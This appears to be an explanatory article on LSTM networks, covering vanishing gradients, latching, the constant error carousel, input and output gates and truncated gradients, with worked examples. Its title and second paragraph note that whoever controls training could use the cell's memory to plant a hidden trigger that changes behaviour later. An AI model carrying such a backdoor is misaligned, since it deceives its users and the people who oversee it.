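# Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM): How Its Gates Hold Information over Long Sequences, and How a Hidden Trigger Can Be Kept There

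## Recurrent networks and their short-term memory

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a type of neural network for data that arrive in order, such as speech, text or sensor readings. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) so that a network could learn from an event even if it matters only hundreds of steps later. Earlier networks could do this in principle, but they seldom learned to use inputs more than about ten steps old. LSTM adds a memory cell, which carries a value from step to step, and gates, which are learned units that control what enters and leaves the cell. The 1997 cell had an input gate and an output gate. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate, now part of the standard design, in 1999–2000.

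Someone who controls a recurrent network's training can also use this memory to hide a trigger, by training the network to detect a brief input pattern, keep a record of it and change its behaviour much later. Both this use and the ordinary one depend on how the network stores information about earlier inputs.

### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of units, each of which computes one number, its activation. A unit takes numbers from the network's input or from other units and multiplies each by a weight, which sets how strongly that number counts. It adds up the products and its bias, a constant, then applies a fixed function f to the total z. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, z is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the activation is f(1).

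LSTM uses two such curves. The logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(1) is 0.73, σ(4) is 0.98 and σ(−4) is 0.02. A sigmoid unit can therefore behave almost like a switch, which makes it suitable as a gate. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1, so its output can be positive or negative; tanh(1) is 0.76. Both curves are smooth, and the slopes needed for training can be computed from the activations themselves, as σ(1 − σ) for the sigmoid and 1 − tanh² for the hyperbolic tangent.

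### How a recurrent network carries its past

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, maps an input to an output and retains no information about earlier inputs. A designer can supply a window of recent inputs, say the last five, but the network then has no access to anything older, which makes it a poor fit for many problems. Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a German diploma thesis on dynamic neural networks, gives the example of a network that steers a vehicle through a maze and receives an error only at a dead end, when the turn that mattered may have been many steps earlier.

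A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own previous activations back in as input. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, a textbook chapter, define it as any network with a cycle in its connections. The simplest common form, with a bias included, updates itself like this:

h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the list of input numbers at step t, and h(t) is the list of activations of the hidden units, the units between input and output. The matrix W holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, U holds the weights from the previous hidden activations to the new ones, and b holds the biases. The curve f acts on each unit separately, and the matrix V turns h(t) into an output. With 101 inputs and 10 hidden units, W has 1,010 entries and U has 100. The same matrices apply at every step, so a network of fixed size can read a sequence of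 any length. Because h(t) depends on h(t−1), which depends on h(t−2), and so on back to the start, an input from any earlier step can affect the output, though the effect may be too small to be useful.

A small task from the 1997 paper illustrates this demand. The first symbol of a sequence is either x or y, with equal probability. (These labels are unrelated to the input list x(t).) A long run of irrelevant symbols follows, and at the end the network must output the first symbol. A network that has lost the first symbol has only a 50% chance of being right. The time lag is the number of steps between the symbol and its use.

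Take the smallest possible network for this: one tanh unit with an input weight of 1, a recurrent weight of 0.5, no bias and a starting value of 0. Code x as 1, y as −1 and an irrelevant symbol as 0. After x and two irrelevant symbols the unit has gone through these values:

- h(1) = tanh(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.76
- h(2) = tanh(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.76) = 0.36
- h(3) = tanh(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.18

If the sequence had begun with y, the values would be the same but negative. The sign at step three therefore still gives the right answer, but the distance between the two cases has shrunk from 1.52 to 0.36. Irrelevant symbols are also rarely all zeros, and one that lowered the total by 0.3 at step three would flip the sign and make the answer wrong.

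### Two kinds of memory

In the name "long short-term memory", "short-term memory" refers to a network's activations, which represent recent inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber distinguish these from the weights, which change slowly and form the network's long-term memory. In the tiny network above, the weights 1 and 0.5 are the same whichever symbol comes first. They change only during training, and they hold what the network has learned from all its training sequences. The activations 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18 belong to one sequence. In the 1997 experiments, the activations went back to zero before the next sequence.

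An LSTM extends the short-term memory of a recurrent network. This memory still consists of activations and disappears at a reset, but it can last for hundreds of steps within a sequence.

In the naming task, the weights store the rule "at the end, give the first symbol", while the activations store the fact that this particular sequence began with y. Someone who inspected every weight of a trained network could, in principle, work out the rule, but not which symbol the current sequence began with.

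### Training by backpropagation through time

Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. It starts from small random values, which in the 1997 experiments lay between −0.2 and 0.2 or between −0.1 and 0.1. It then measures the error E on training sequences and computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how fast E would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

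new weight = old weight − α × gradient

The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and the procedure repeats over thousands of sequences.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so the gradient for each weight must sum its effects across all steps. Backpropagation through time computes this gradient by unrolling the network, which means copying all the units for each step and connecting each copy to the next with the same weights. A three-step sequence becomes a feedforward network with three hidden layers, each receiving its own input. Hochreiter notes that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that, for sequences of limited length, every network with cycles has an equivalent without them. Jurafsky and Martin describe training as a forward pass that computes and saves the activations, followed by a backward pass that goes through the steps in reverse and computes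 an error signal at each.

Suppose the tiny network should output 1 when the sequence began with x. Its output was 0.18. With the error defined as E = ½(1 − h(3))², let δ(t) stand for the error signal at step t, the rate at which E changes with the unit's total at that step. Going backwards, each δ is the later one multiplied by the recurrent weight and by the slope of the curve:

- δ(3) = −(1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.18²) = −0.79
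- δ(2) = −0.79 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.36²) = −0.34
- δ(1) = −0.34 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.76²) = −0.07

The gradient of a weight is δ(t) times the weight's input at step t, summed over all steps.

| Step | Input | h(t) | δ(t) | Share of the input weight's gradient | Share of the recurrent weight's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.79 | 0 | −0.29 |
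| Sum | | | | −0.07 | −0.55 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the input weight rises from 1 to 1.007 and the recurrent weight from 0.5 to 0.555. The output on the same sequence then rises from 0.18 to 0.22, a little closer to the target.

The input weight barely changed because only step one contributes to its gradient, and the error signal had shrunk from 0.79 to 0.07 by the time it reached that step. This fading is a minor problem over two steps, but over a hundred it leaves practically nothing to learn from. LSTM was designed to prevent it.

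Backpropagation through time must also store the activations of every step until the backward pass. For very long inputs, Jurafsky and Martin suggest cutting the sequence into segments and treating each as a separate training item, but then an error in one segment cannot correct how the network handled an input in an earlier one. An older alternative, real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), computes its gradients forwards while the network reads, so it doesn't need to store the sequence. However, it requires more computation, which Hochreiter put at the order of n⁴ per step for a network of n units. Its gradients also fade, because both methods compute the same gradient over a complete sequence with fixed weights.

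### The naming task as a test

Hochreiter used an early form of the task in 1991. One sequence began with a and the other with x, both continued with the same ten symbols, and the network had to identify which sequence it had read. In the 1997 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built three versions. In the first, the middle is a fixed list of symbols and the last symbol repeats the first, so a network trained to predict each next symbol can reliably predict the last only if it has stored the first. The second version replaces the fixed list with random symbols. In the third and hardest, the length also varies, an end marker marks when to answer, and the minimum lag is set as high as about 1,000 steps. Each symbol has its own input unit, which is 1 when that symbol appears and 0 otherwise.

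A network succeeded on the first version if none of its outputs was off by 0.25 or more during 10,000 sequences in a row. A conventional recurrent network trained with RTRL succeeded in 78% of trials at a lag of 4 steps with its best learning rate, but never at a lag of 10, even after five million training sequences. LSTM succeeded in every trial at a lag of 100, after an average of 5,040 sequences. With random symbols in the middle, the average rose only to 5,680.

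Conventional networks can, however, learn to bridge ten steps. In the 1991 thesis, a recurrent network with a single hidden unit learned the ten-step task after 50,000 sequences at one learning rate and 5,000 at a higher one. That network had one output and only had to tell two sequences apart, whereas the 1997 networks had to predict every symbol. The time lag at which conventional training breaks down depends on what else the network must learn at the same time.

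A long lag does not by itself make a test hard. In their 1996 conference paper *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried random guessing on a popular benchmark in which the first number of a sequence decides its class and the rest is noise. They drew all the weights at random, tested the network, and repeated this until one worked. On sequences of 500 to 600 steps, this took 718 draws on average. The best of six earlier methods had needed 6,400 sequence presentations, on sequences of at most 100 steps. Yoshua Bengio, who had tested those methods with colleagues, pointed out to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that guessing may do worse with other input codings or other noise. Still, random guessing can find a way to hold one bit in a network with only a few weights. The naming task at a lag of 100 involves some 10,500 weights, far too many for guessing to work.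 It also includes no short sequences from which a network could first learn the rule and then extend it to longer ones.

### From thesis to journal

Hochreiter submitted the thesis at the Technical University of Munich on 15 June 1991, under Schmidhuber's supervision. It analyzes the fading error and contains much of what became LSTM: a linear unit that feeds its value back to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0, and a proposal for a second unit that multiplies the first one's input, in effect an early input gate. In five runs of the naming task with 100 symbols after the first, a network with such a linear unit reduced its largest error to between 0.1 and 0.3 after 4,000 to 5,600 sequences.

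Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the name in a 1995 technical report, *Long Short-Term Memory*. The report's December 1996 revision describes the same two-gate cell as their 1997 article in *Neural Computation*, which people usually cite. Schmidhuber later said on the website Serious Science that by the end of the 2010s the article was drawing more citations per year than any other computer science paper of the twentieth century.

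## Why error signals fade over long time lags

In the tiny network with a recurrent weight of 0.5, the error signal shrank from 0.79 to 0.07 over two backward steps, because each step multiplied it by the recurrent weight and by the slope of the unit's curve. In 1991, Hochreiter analyzed the effect of this repeated multiplication over longer lags. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber restated the result in 1997 as their reason for designing a new kind of unit.

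### One factor per step

Let f′(z) stand for the slope of the curve at total z, and w for the weight of a unit's connection to itself. One backward step gives δ(t−1) = f′(z(t−1)) × w × δ(t). After q steps the error signal is

δ(t−q) = δ(t) × [f′(z(t−1)) w] × [f′(z(t−2)) w] × … × [f′(z(t−q)) w]

The product has q factors. If their absolute values are all below some constant less than 1, the product shrinks exponentially with the lag and the gradient vanishes. If they are all above some constant greater than 1, the product grows exponentially and the gradient explodes.

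In a network of n units, an error can pass from any unit to any other at each step. It has n^(q−1) possible paths between two given units over q steps, or a billion for ten units and ten steps. Each path contributes a product of q factors, and the error that arrives is the sum of these products. Some products are positive and some are negative, so adding units doesn't necessarily let more of the error through.

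The slope of the logistic sigmoid peaks at 0.25, when σ is 0.5, so every factor on a path is below 1 as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute value. The table shows the largest share of an error that can remain along one path.

| Weight | Largest factor per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 × 10^−13 | 8 × 10^−131 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 8 × 10^−31 |
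| 3.9 | 0.975 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 |

The 1997 experiments started with weights no larger than the one in the first row.

The limit of 4 holds for a single path. The number of paths grows with the lag, so a guarantee for a whole network of n units requires weights below 4/n. The error that reaches one unit from another after q steps is at most n × (n × w_max / 4)^q, where w_max is the largest weight. For ten units and weights up to 0.2, this bound is 10 × 0.5^q, or about 8 × 10^−30 after 100 steps.

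This bound describes an extreme case in which all slopes are at their maximum and no paths cancel. The 1991 thesis also estimated a typical case, with random signs and a mean slope of 0.22, the average for activations between 0.2 and 0.8. Its formula implies that each further step multiplies the expected error by roughly the product of the mean slope, the mean absolute weight and the square root of the number of units. With 16 units and the thesis's starting value of 0.1 for the mean absolute weight, this factor is about 0.09. The mean absolute weight usually grew during training, but very slowly.

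### Why larger weights and faster learning do not help

Starting with larger weights does not solve the problem, because a larger weight also produces a larger total, which moves the sigmoid towards its flat ends. For a unit with a previous activation of 0.5 and no bias or other input, z is 0.5w. A weight of 2 then gives a slope of 0.197 and a factor of 0.39. The factor is 0.42 at a weight of 4, 0.14 at 8 and 0.0009 at 20, and it never exceeds 0.45. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber give the general rule that, for a constant activation other than zero, the slope eventually falls faster than the weight rises.

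A bias can offset the weight and hold the unit's total input near zero, where the slope is 0.25. But if the unit's weight to itself is above 4, this balance is unstable. Any small disturbance grows at each step until the unit settles at a higher or lower value, where the factor is below 1 again. Large starting weights have another drawback, since some will have to pass through zero to change sign during training.

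A higher learning rate does not fix the fading error signal, because it multiplies the contributions of all steps equally. An input 100 steps back still has the same influence relative to a recent one.

### What exactly vanishes

The gradient as a whole can remain large when its long-range contributions vanish. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) show this by writing the gradient as a sum of contributions from different steps in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Suppose the last step contributes 1 to a weight's gradient, and each earlier step contributes half as much as the one after it. The sum approaches 2, so the weight changes at a normal speed, but the steps ten or more back together supply only about 0.1% of the sum.

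Such a network learns almost entirely from recent inputs. In the naming task, these are the irrelevant symbols, and the one input that could correct the answer barely affects how the weights change. A falling training error is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning a long dependency, because short-range patterns alone can lower the error.

### Forgetting and fading

In the tiny network, the distance between the states for x and y shrank in the forward pass, which is forgetting, and the error signal shrank in the backward pass, which is fading. Forgetting and fading are related, because the product of factors that scales the error also measures how much a tiny change in an old state alters a later one, but one can occur without the other.

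If the recurrent weight of the tanh unit is raised from 0.5 to 2, the unit settles at 0.96 if it started positive and at −0.96 if it started negative. Without further input, it keeps that sign indefinitely. At either value, though, the slope of tanh is 0.083 and the factor per step is 0.17, so an error shrinks to about 2 × 10^−8 of its size after ten steps. Similarly, a light switch stays up or down indefinitely, and a slight push does not change its position.

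A network can also forget when no error travels back through it. In an echo state network, the designer draws the recurrent weights at random and never trains them. Pascanu and colleagues point out that these weights are usually small enough that the effect of any input fades exponentially.

Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* uses information theory to connect the two effects. A stable network must not expand the volume of its possible states from one step to the next. In practice it usually shrinks that volume, and so loses information about the past. This explains well how a network loses a precise number. It applies less well to a single bit, because all positive states can collapse to 0.96 and all negative ones to −0.96 while the network still keeps the sign.

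### Storing a bit against noise

The unit with a weight of 2 is an example of latching, which means holding a record of a brief event after it has passed. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, asked whether gradient descent can teach a network to do this. They required the network to store information for any length of time, resist irrelevant inputs, and learn in reasonable time, and they argued that the first two requirements conflict with the third.

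1. To hold a bit indefinitely, a network must keep its state within one region of possible values for one answer and outside it for the other.
2. It can do so if each region surrounds an attractor, a state or set of states to which the network returns. The proof assumes a hyperbolic attractor, at which all eigenvalues of the update's derivative are below 1 in absolute value. For a single unit, this means that the factor f′(z)w is below 1.
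3. To resist noise, the state must stay where each step shrinks small differences. If each step at least halves them within a distance d of the undisturbed path, noise of up to d/2 per step cannot push the state further away than d. Where steps enlarge differences, a small disturbance can carry the state to the wrong attractor.
4. When every step shrinks small differences, the derivative of the current state with respect to an old one is a product of shrinking factors, and it approaches zero as the lag grows.
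5. That derivative scales the old step's contribution to the gradient of every weight, so the contribution vanishes beside those of recent steps.

Gradients therefore shrink as they pass back through a network that latches a bit robustly in this sense. This creates a dilemma for a network in which part A must detect an event and part B must store it. Until B can latch, A's output hardly affects the final error, and once B latches well, the error signal fades before it reaches A.

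Bengio and colleagues also tested a single tanh unit. Training could adjust its first three inputs, the remaining inputs were random noise, and the target at the end was 0.8 or −0.8. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the starting weight was small, and it succeeded even less often with longer sequences. Fading may not be the only cause of these failures. With a weight of 2, the stored sign cannot flip as long as every input is smaller than 0.53 in magnitude, but with the weight of 1.25 used in the test of longer sequences, that limit drops to 0.08. The noise in that test had a variance of 0.2, so its typical magnitude was around 0.45, enough to flip the sign occasionally.

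Bengio and colleagues conclude that gradient descent becomes increasingly inefficient as the lag grows, but the theorem does not rule out learning long lags. They note that starting with short sequences quickly brings the weights into the right range, and they leave open what happens with chaotic attractors.

### A linear unit with a self-weight of 1

The argument does not cover a linear unit that adds each new input to its old value:

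s(t) = s(t−1) + input(t)

Here the slope and the self-weight are both 1, so each factor is exactly 1 and an error signal keeps its full size over any lag. The second premise does not hold, because the unit has no separate attractors. It keeps whatever value it has, and nothing pulls it back to that value after a disturbance.

However, noise accumulates in the linear unit. Suppose the unit stores 1 or −1 and each later step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the stored value, and the sign is wrong in about 16% of cases. The linear unit therefore avoids the vanishing gradient by giving up the resistance to noise that the theorem requires.

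Learning the self-weight would also be difficult, because small errors in it compound. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.99 reduces a value to 37% of its size, and a weight of 1.01 multiplies it by 2.7. More generally, according to Hochreiter's thesis, the product of factors changes exponentially with the weights, so keeping it near 1 takes a very small learning rate and a long time. The 1997 cell fixes the self-weight at 1, an arrangement called the constant error carousel, and uses gates to keep irrelevant inputs out.

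### Remedies before 1997

Several researchers had tried to slow the decay. Michael Mozer gave units time constants, so that each kept a set fraction of its old value at each step. A fraction of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the value after 100 steps, while 0.99 leaves 37%. The right fraction depends on the lag, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that someone has to tune it from outside. A high fraction also makes a unit slow to respond, so it suits gradual trends better than brief events. Sun and colleagues instead added the scaled new input to the old activation. This stopped the fading, but irrelevant inputs disturbed the stored value, as in the linear unit above.

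Time-delay neural networks feed activations from several earlier steps directly into the current one, so the error can travel back in longer jumps. With a ten-step delay, it covers a lag of 100 steps in ten jumps. If each jump halves the error, 0.001 of it remains, compared with 8 × 10^−31 after 100 single-step jumps. However, longer delay lines need more weights, and the error still decays over lags longer than the longest delay, only more slowly. Mark Ring's method added a unit whenever an existing one received conflicting error signals. It could learn very quickly, but a lag of 100 steps might require 100 extra units, and the resulting network didn't generalize to lags it had not seen.

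Schmidhuber's sequence chunker shortened the sequence instead. One network learns to predict the next input, and only the inputs it fails to predict go on to a second network. If the middle of the naming task is always the same list of symbols, the first network learns the list, and the second network receives the first and last symbols one after the other. The chunker solved this version at a lag of 100 in 33% of trials, after an average of 32,400 sequences, over six times as many as LSTM needed. On some grammar tasks chunkers bridged more than 1,000 steps. However, they can only compress predictable stretches, so they don't help when the middle is random.

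Bengio and colleagues also compared different ways to search for weights. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, solved all three of their test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. A method that rescaled each step's contribution by the curvature of the error did better than ordinary backpropagation, but it also got worse as lags grew. Their most promising method used units that switch abruptly between two values, together with an artificial error signal that does not fade as it travels around a loop. In a later article, Hochreiter doubts that such units could learn to store precise real numbers.

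### Exploding gradients and clipping

When the factors exceed 1, the error signal grows instead of fading. Hochreiter encountered this problem before 1991 in networks where some of the weights stayed fixed during training. The other weights sometimes grew until they caused numerical overflow, and a very small learning rate only delayed this.

Pascanu and colleagues explain the effect with a linear unit that starts at x₀ and receives no input. After t steps with recurrent weight w, its value is x₀w^t, which changes with w at a rate of t × x₀ × w^(t−1). For a starting value of 0.5 and 50 steps, this rate is 0.14 at w = 0.9 but about 2,700 at w = 1.1. A plot of the error against the weights therefore has flat regions next to steep walls. One ordinary update at a wall can move the weights far from the values training had reached.

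Their remedy is to clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a threshold, the algorithm scales it down to that threshold and keeps its direction. With a threshold of 5, a gradient of (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (3, 4). Tomas Mikolov had earlier clipped each component separately, with similar results. In a test of next-character prediction, clipping reduced the error on new text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. In *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012), Bengio, Boulanger-Lewandowski and Pascanu combined clipping with other techniques and again improved results on text and music.

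Clipping scales the contributions of recent and distant steps alike, so it cannot restore one that has vanished. Pascanu and colleagues tested this on a task from the 1997 paper, in which a network must report the order of two symbols placed far apart. Beyond a sequence length of 20, training failed with or without clipping. They then added a penalty whenever the error signal changed magnitude on its way back. This penalty needs clipping as well, because it moves the network away from its attractors and closer to the boundaries between them, which makes explosions more likely. With both measures, a conventional recurrent network succeeded in every trial at lengths of up to 200, and it could handle sequences twice as long as those in training. Conventional networks can therefore avoid fading, although this takes deliberate effort.

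### Does fading predict failure?

*Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks* finds evidence against researchers' decades-old assumption that a network with vanishing gradients would learn long dependencies poorly. Its more than 40,000 training runs covered seven network designs, including LSTM, on image and text tasks, and some runs added 1,000 steps of noise. Some networks learned well even though their error signals faded or exploded. The change in the signal between the last step and the first explained about a quarter of the variation in final results and less than 1% of the variation during training. The learning rate had a substantial effect.

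These results do not affect the product formula, which follows directly from the chain rule. They also fit the 1994 argument in one respect, because a network that has learned to latch should have fading gradients, so finding them after training does not indicate failure. A separate test poses a more serious challenge, to the second premise. In it, a four-unit network learned to report one particular input from a random series of 1s and −1s. After only its output weights were retrained, the network still did so with less than 1% error on series of 800 inputs, and its behaviour did not match a hyperbolic attractor. The theorem is valid for the networks it describes, but trained networks can store information in other ways.

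Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) found in *The RNN Homunculus* that even LSTMs fail on long sequences if every training example has a long lag, because the error signals that should train the gates also fade.

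## The 1997 memory cell and its input and output gates

An error signal fades or explodes because each step backward in time multiplies it by f′(z)w, the slope of a unit's activation function times the weight on the unit's connection to itself. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started with a unit for which this factor is exactly 1. That unit stores a value well but cannot control what enters or leaves it, so they added an input gate and an output gate.

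### Deriving the constant error carousel

The requirement is f′(z) × w = 1 for every total z. The slope must therefore be 1/w everywhere, which makes the curve a straight line, f(z) = z/w. Without other input, the unit's next total is w times its current activation y(t), so

y(t+1) = f(w × y(t)) = w × y(t) / w = y(t)

A unit that returns errors unchanged in the backward pass also keeps its stored value in the forward pass. Any nonzero weight w would work if the activation function were linear with slope 1/w. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took the simplest case, w = 1 and f(z) = z, and named it the constant error carousel. They compare it to one of Mozer's units with a time constant of 1.0, which would suit a lag of any length.

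### The two weight conflicts

A carousel is useful only if other units can write to it and read from it, and ordinary weights handle both badly. The embedded Reber grammar, one of the 1997 benchmarks, illustrates the problem. Each string in this small artificial language consists of B, then T or P, then an inner string that may itself contain Ts and Ps, then the second symbol again, and finally E. The network must predict the next symbol at every step, so it has to hold the second symbol until the inner string ends.

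Suppose a carousel unit receives T with a weight of 1 and P with a weight of −1. In the string B T B P V P S E T E, the second symbol sets the unit to 1. The two Ps in the inner string then lower it to 0 and to −1, so its sign indicates P when the network needs the answer. Doubling or halving both weights doesn't help, because it scales both the stored value and the disturbances. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call this the input weight conflict, because the same weight must be used to store an input at one moment and to ignore it at another.

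Training cannot easily resolve the conflict either. The carousel carries the error back at full size to every earlier step, including those at which the unit should have ignored its input. These steps contribute to the weight's gradient as strongly as the step whose input it should have stored, and often with the opposite sign.

The output weight conflict is the same problem in the unit's outgoing weights. If the unit holds 1 and feeds the output unit for T with a weight of 3, it adds 3 to that output's total at every step. This helps near the end of the string but interferes during the inner string, where T may be impossible. Such interference can appear late in training, because a network usually learns the easy short-range predictions first. When it then begins to use the stored symbol, outputs that were already correct can become wrong.

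Both conflicts also occur over short lags, but a longer lag makes them worse because more inputs can disturb the stored value, which can in turn interfere with more outputs. According to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, the bare carousel works only on certain simple problems, where each symbol has its own input and output unit and input patterns do not repeat. In those problems, training can set the weights of the irrelevant symbols to zero.

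### A gate for each conflict

The 1997 cell leaves the weights as they are and multiplies the signals by gates. An input gate, in(t), scales whatever is about to enter the carousel. An output gate, out(t), scales whatever the cell sends to other units. With s for the cell state and y for the cell's output, the equations are:

s(0) = 0

s(t) = s(t−1) + in(t) × g(net(t))

y(t) = out(t) × h(s(t))

Here net(t) is the weighted total that arrives at the cell's input. Each gate is a logistic sigmoid unit with its own weights and its own total, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The functions g and h are stretched sigmoids:

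- g(z) = 4σ(z) − 2, which runs from −2 to 2, limits how much a single step can add to the state.
- h(z) = 2σ(z) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, limits the output however large the state becomes.

This h is a function, unrelated to the list of hidden activations h(t) in a conventional network. In later notation, the gated output y(t) is the hidden state. Later versions usually use tanh for both functions.

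A gate can respond differently to the same symbol at different points in a string because its weighted sum includes more than the current input. In most of the 1997 experiments, gates and cells also received the previous outputs of all cells and gates. If those outputs differ enough, a T can open the input gate at the start of a string and leave it shut later. An ordinary input weight cannot do this because it multiplies a T by the same number every time.

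### Memory cell blocks

Several cells can share one input gate and one output gate, forming what Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call a memory cell block. The cells in a block all write and read at the same moments, but each has its own input weights and holds its own value. A block suits information that is hard to code as a single number.

Sharing gates also saves weights. Three single cells need three cell inputs and six gates, each with a full set of incoming weights, whereas a block of three cells needs three cell inputs and only two gates. For the Reber grammar, a network with four single cells had 264 weights, and one with three blocks of two cells had 276, so the two extra cells added only 12 weights.

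### Holding one symbol for 500 steps

One cell can store the first symbol of the naming task, x or y, as follows. The input gate has a bias of −6.91 and a weight of 9.85 from the input units for x and y. When either symbol appears, the gate's total is 2.94 and the gate opens to 0.95. The cell input has a weight of 2.94 from x and −2.94 from y, so g is 1.8 for x and −1.8 for y. After x, the cell state is

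s(1) = 0 + 0.95 × 1.8 = 1.71

When a symbol is irrelevant, the gate receives only its bias, so its value falls to 0.001. If each irrelevant symbol drives g to its limit of 2 or −2, it changes the state by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If all 500 of these changes have the same sign, the state drifts by 1.0, to 0.71 or 2.71. If the signs are random, the typical drift is 0.002 × √500, or about 0.04. In both cases, the sign of the state still identifies x.

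A sigmoid never reaches zero, so a shut gate always leaks a little. How low it gets determines how long the value survives:

| Input gate | Gate's total | Drift after 500 steps, all one sign | Typical drift, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 500 | 22 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

With the input gate at 0.01, the cell withstands random noise, but noise that always has the same sign can overwrite the stored symbol in fewer than 100 steps. The carousel has no attractor to pull the state back, so the cell's resistance to noise depends entirely on the gate.

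At the end of the sequence, the output gate opens to 0.95. Since h(1.71) is 0.69, the cell sends 0.66 to the output units. Before that, an output gate at 0.02 would have let through only 0.014.

### An error signal on its way back

The gates also act on the error. Suppose an error arrives at the cell's output at the last step, 500 steps after x. It passes through these stages:

| Stage | Factor | Value in the example |
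|---|---|---|
| Enters through the output | out × h′(s) | 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.25 |
| Travels back one step within the carousel | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves through the cell input | in × g′(net) | 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.18 |
| Leaves through the input gate | g(net) × slope of the gate | 1.8 × 0.0475 = 0.086 |

The weights into the cell therefore receive 0.25 × 0.18, or about 4% of the error, and the weights into the input gate receive about 2%. These shares are small, but they don't depend on the lag, so they would be the same after five steps as after 500 if the gate values and cell state were the same. In a conventional network that halves the error at each step, only 3 × 10^−151 of it would remain after 500 steps.

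When the output gate is nearly shut, errors barely enter the cell, so mistakes in short-range predictions do not disturb what it has begun to store. The input gate controls which earlier steps receive a correction. Errors that enter the carousel at different times add up, and the carousel cannot separate them, so the gates must scale each error as it enters or leaves.

### The truncated gradient

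The factor of 1 within the carousel is exact only under a condition. The cell's output feeds back into its own input and gates at the next step, so a change in the old state affects the new one along a second route. For a single cell whose output returns to its own input with weight u and to its input gate with weight v, the full derivative over one step is

1 + out(t−1) × h′(s(t−1)) × [in(t) × g′(net(t)) × u + g(net(t)) × in′(t) × v]

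where in′(t) is the slope of the input gate. The 1997 algorithm simply drops everything after the 1. It uses the error that reaches a cell input or a gate to correct the weights there, and then cuts it off, so that nothing travels further back to the units that fed them. An error that has left a cell therefore cannot re-enter it through the output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber are explicit that they can show constant error flow only for this truncated gradient.

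The size of the dropped term depends on the gates, and in an untrained cell it may be large enough to keep error flow from being nearly constant. Early in training, with both gates at 0.5, a state and a cell input of 0, and u at 0.1, the full factor is 1.0125, which multiplies an error by 3.5 over 100 steps. With u at −0.1, only 28% of the error remains after 100 steps. Once the cell is holding a value with its gates nearly closed, at 0.001 and 0.02, the dropped term changes an error by less than 1% over 500 steps, even if u and v are both 1, so error flow is close to constant without truncation.

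Truncation also reduces the computation needed. For each weight into a cell or its input gate, the algorithm keeps a running sum of how strongly the state depends on that weight. In the example, reading x sets this sum to 0.18 for the weight from x to the cell input. The sum stays at 0.18 for 500 steps because x does not appear again. When the error arrives, the algorithm multiplies it by 0.25 on entry and by the stored 0.18, which gives the same 4% as before. It doesn't need to save past activations, so storage doesn't grow with sequence length, and the work per step is proportional to the number of weights.

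Truncating the gradient may make the network miss solutions that require several units to change together. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber give the example of a network that must report whether two widely separated inputs differ. Storing only one of them does not reduce the error at all, so training has no easier first step. The full gradient might help in theory, but they advised against it because it requires more computation and, in a few experiments, made no significant difference. They attributed that result to errors fading quickly outside the carousels.

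### Training with the full gradient today

Practice has since shifted from truncated to full gradients. Alex Graves and Schmidhuber trained LSTM with full backpropagation through time in 2005, and *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), a tutorial and survey, counts their version among the most common in the literature. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, point out that programmers can check a full gradient by changing a weight slightly and measuring how the error changes. A truncated gradient would fail this check even in a correct program, because it omits part of the weight's effect on the error by design.

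Constant error flow is therefore only an approximation in a modern LSTM. Livi (2025) writes out the full derivative for the three-gate LSTM in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*. On the direct path from one cell state to the next, the factor is the value of the forget gate, because that gate multiplies the old state at each step. Other paths run through the hidden state into all three gates and the cell input, and each includes a recurrent weight.

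Summaries often leave out this second set of routes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says the fixed self-weight of 1 ensures that gradients neither vanish nor explode, but doesn't mention truncation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, more carefully describes the forget gate's values as the dominant part of the derivative's diagonal, and concludes that the gradient passes almost unweakened when those values are near 1. But this may not hold when the recurrent weights are large.

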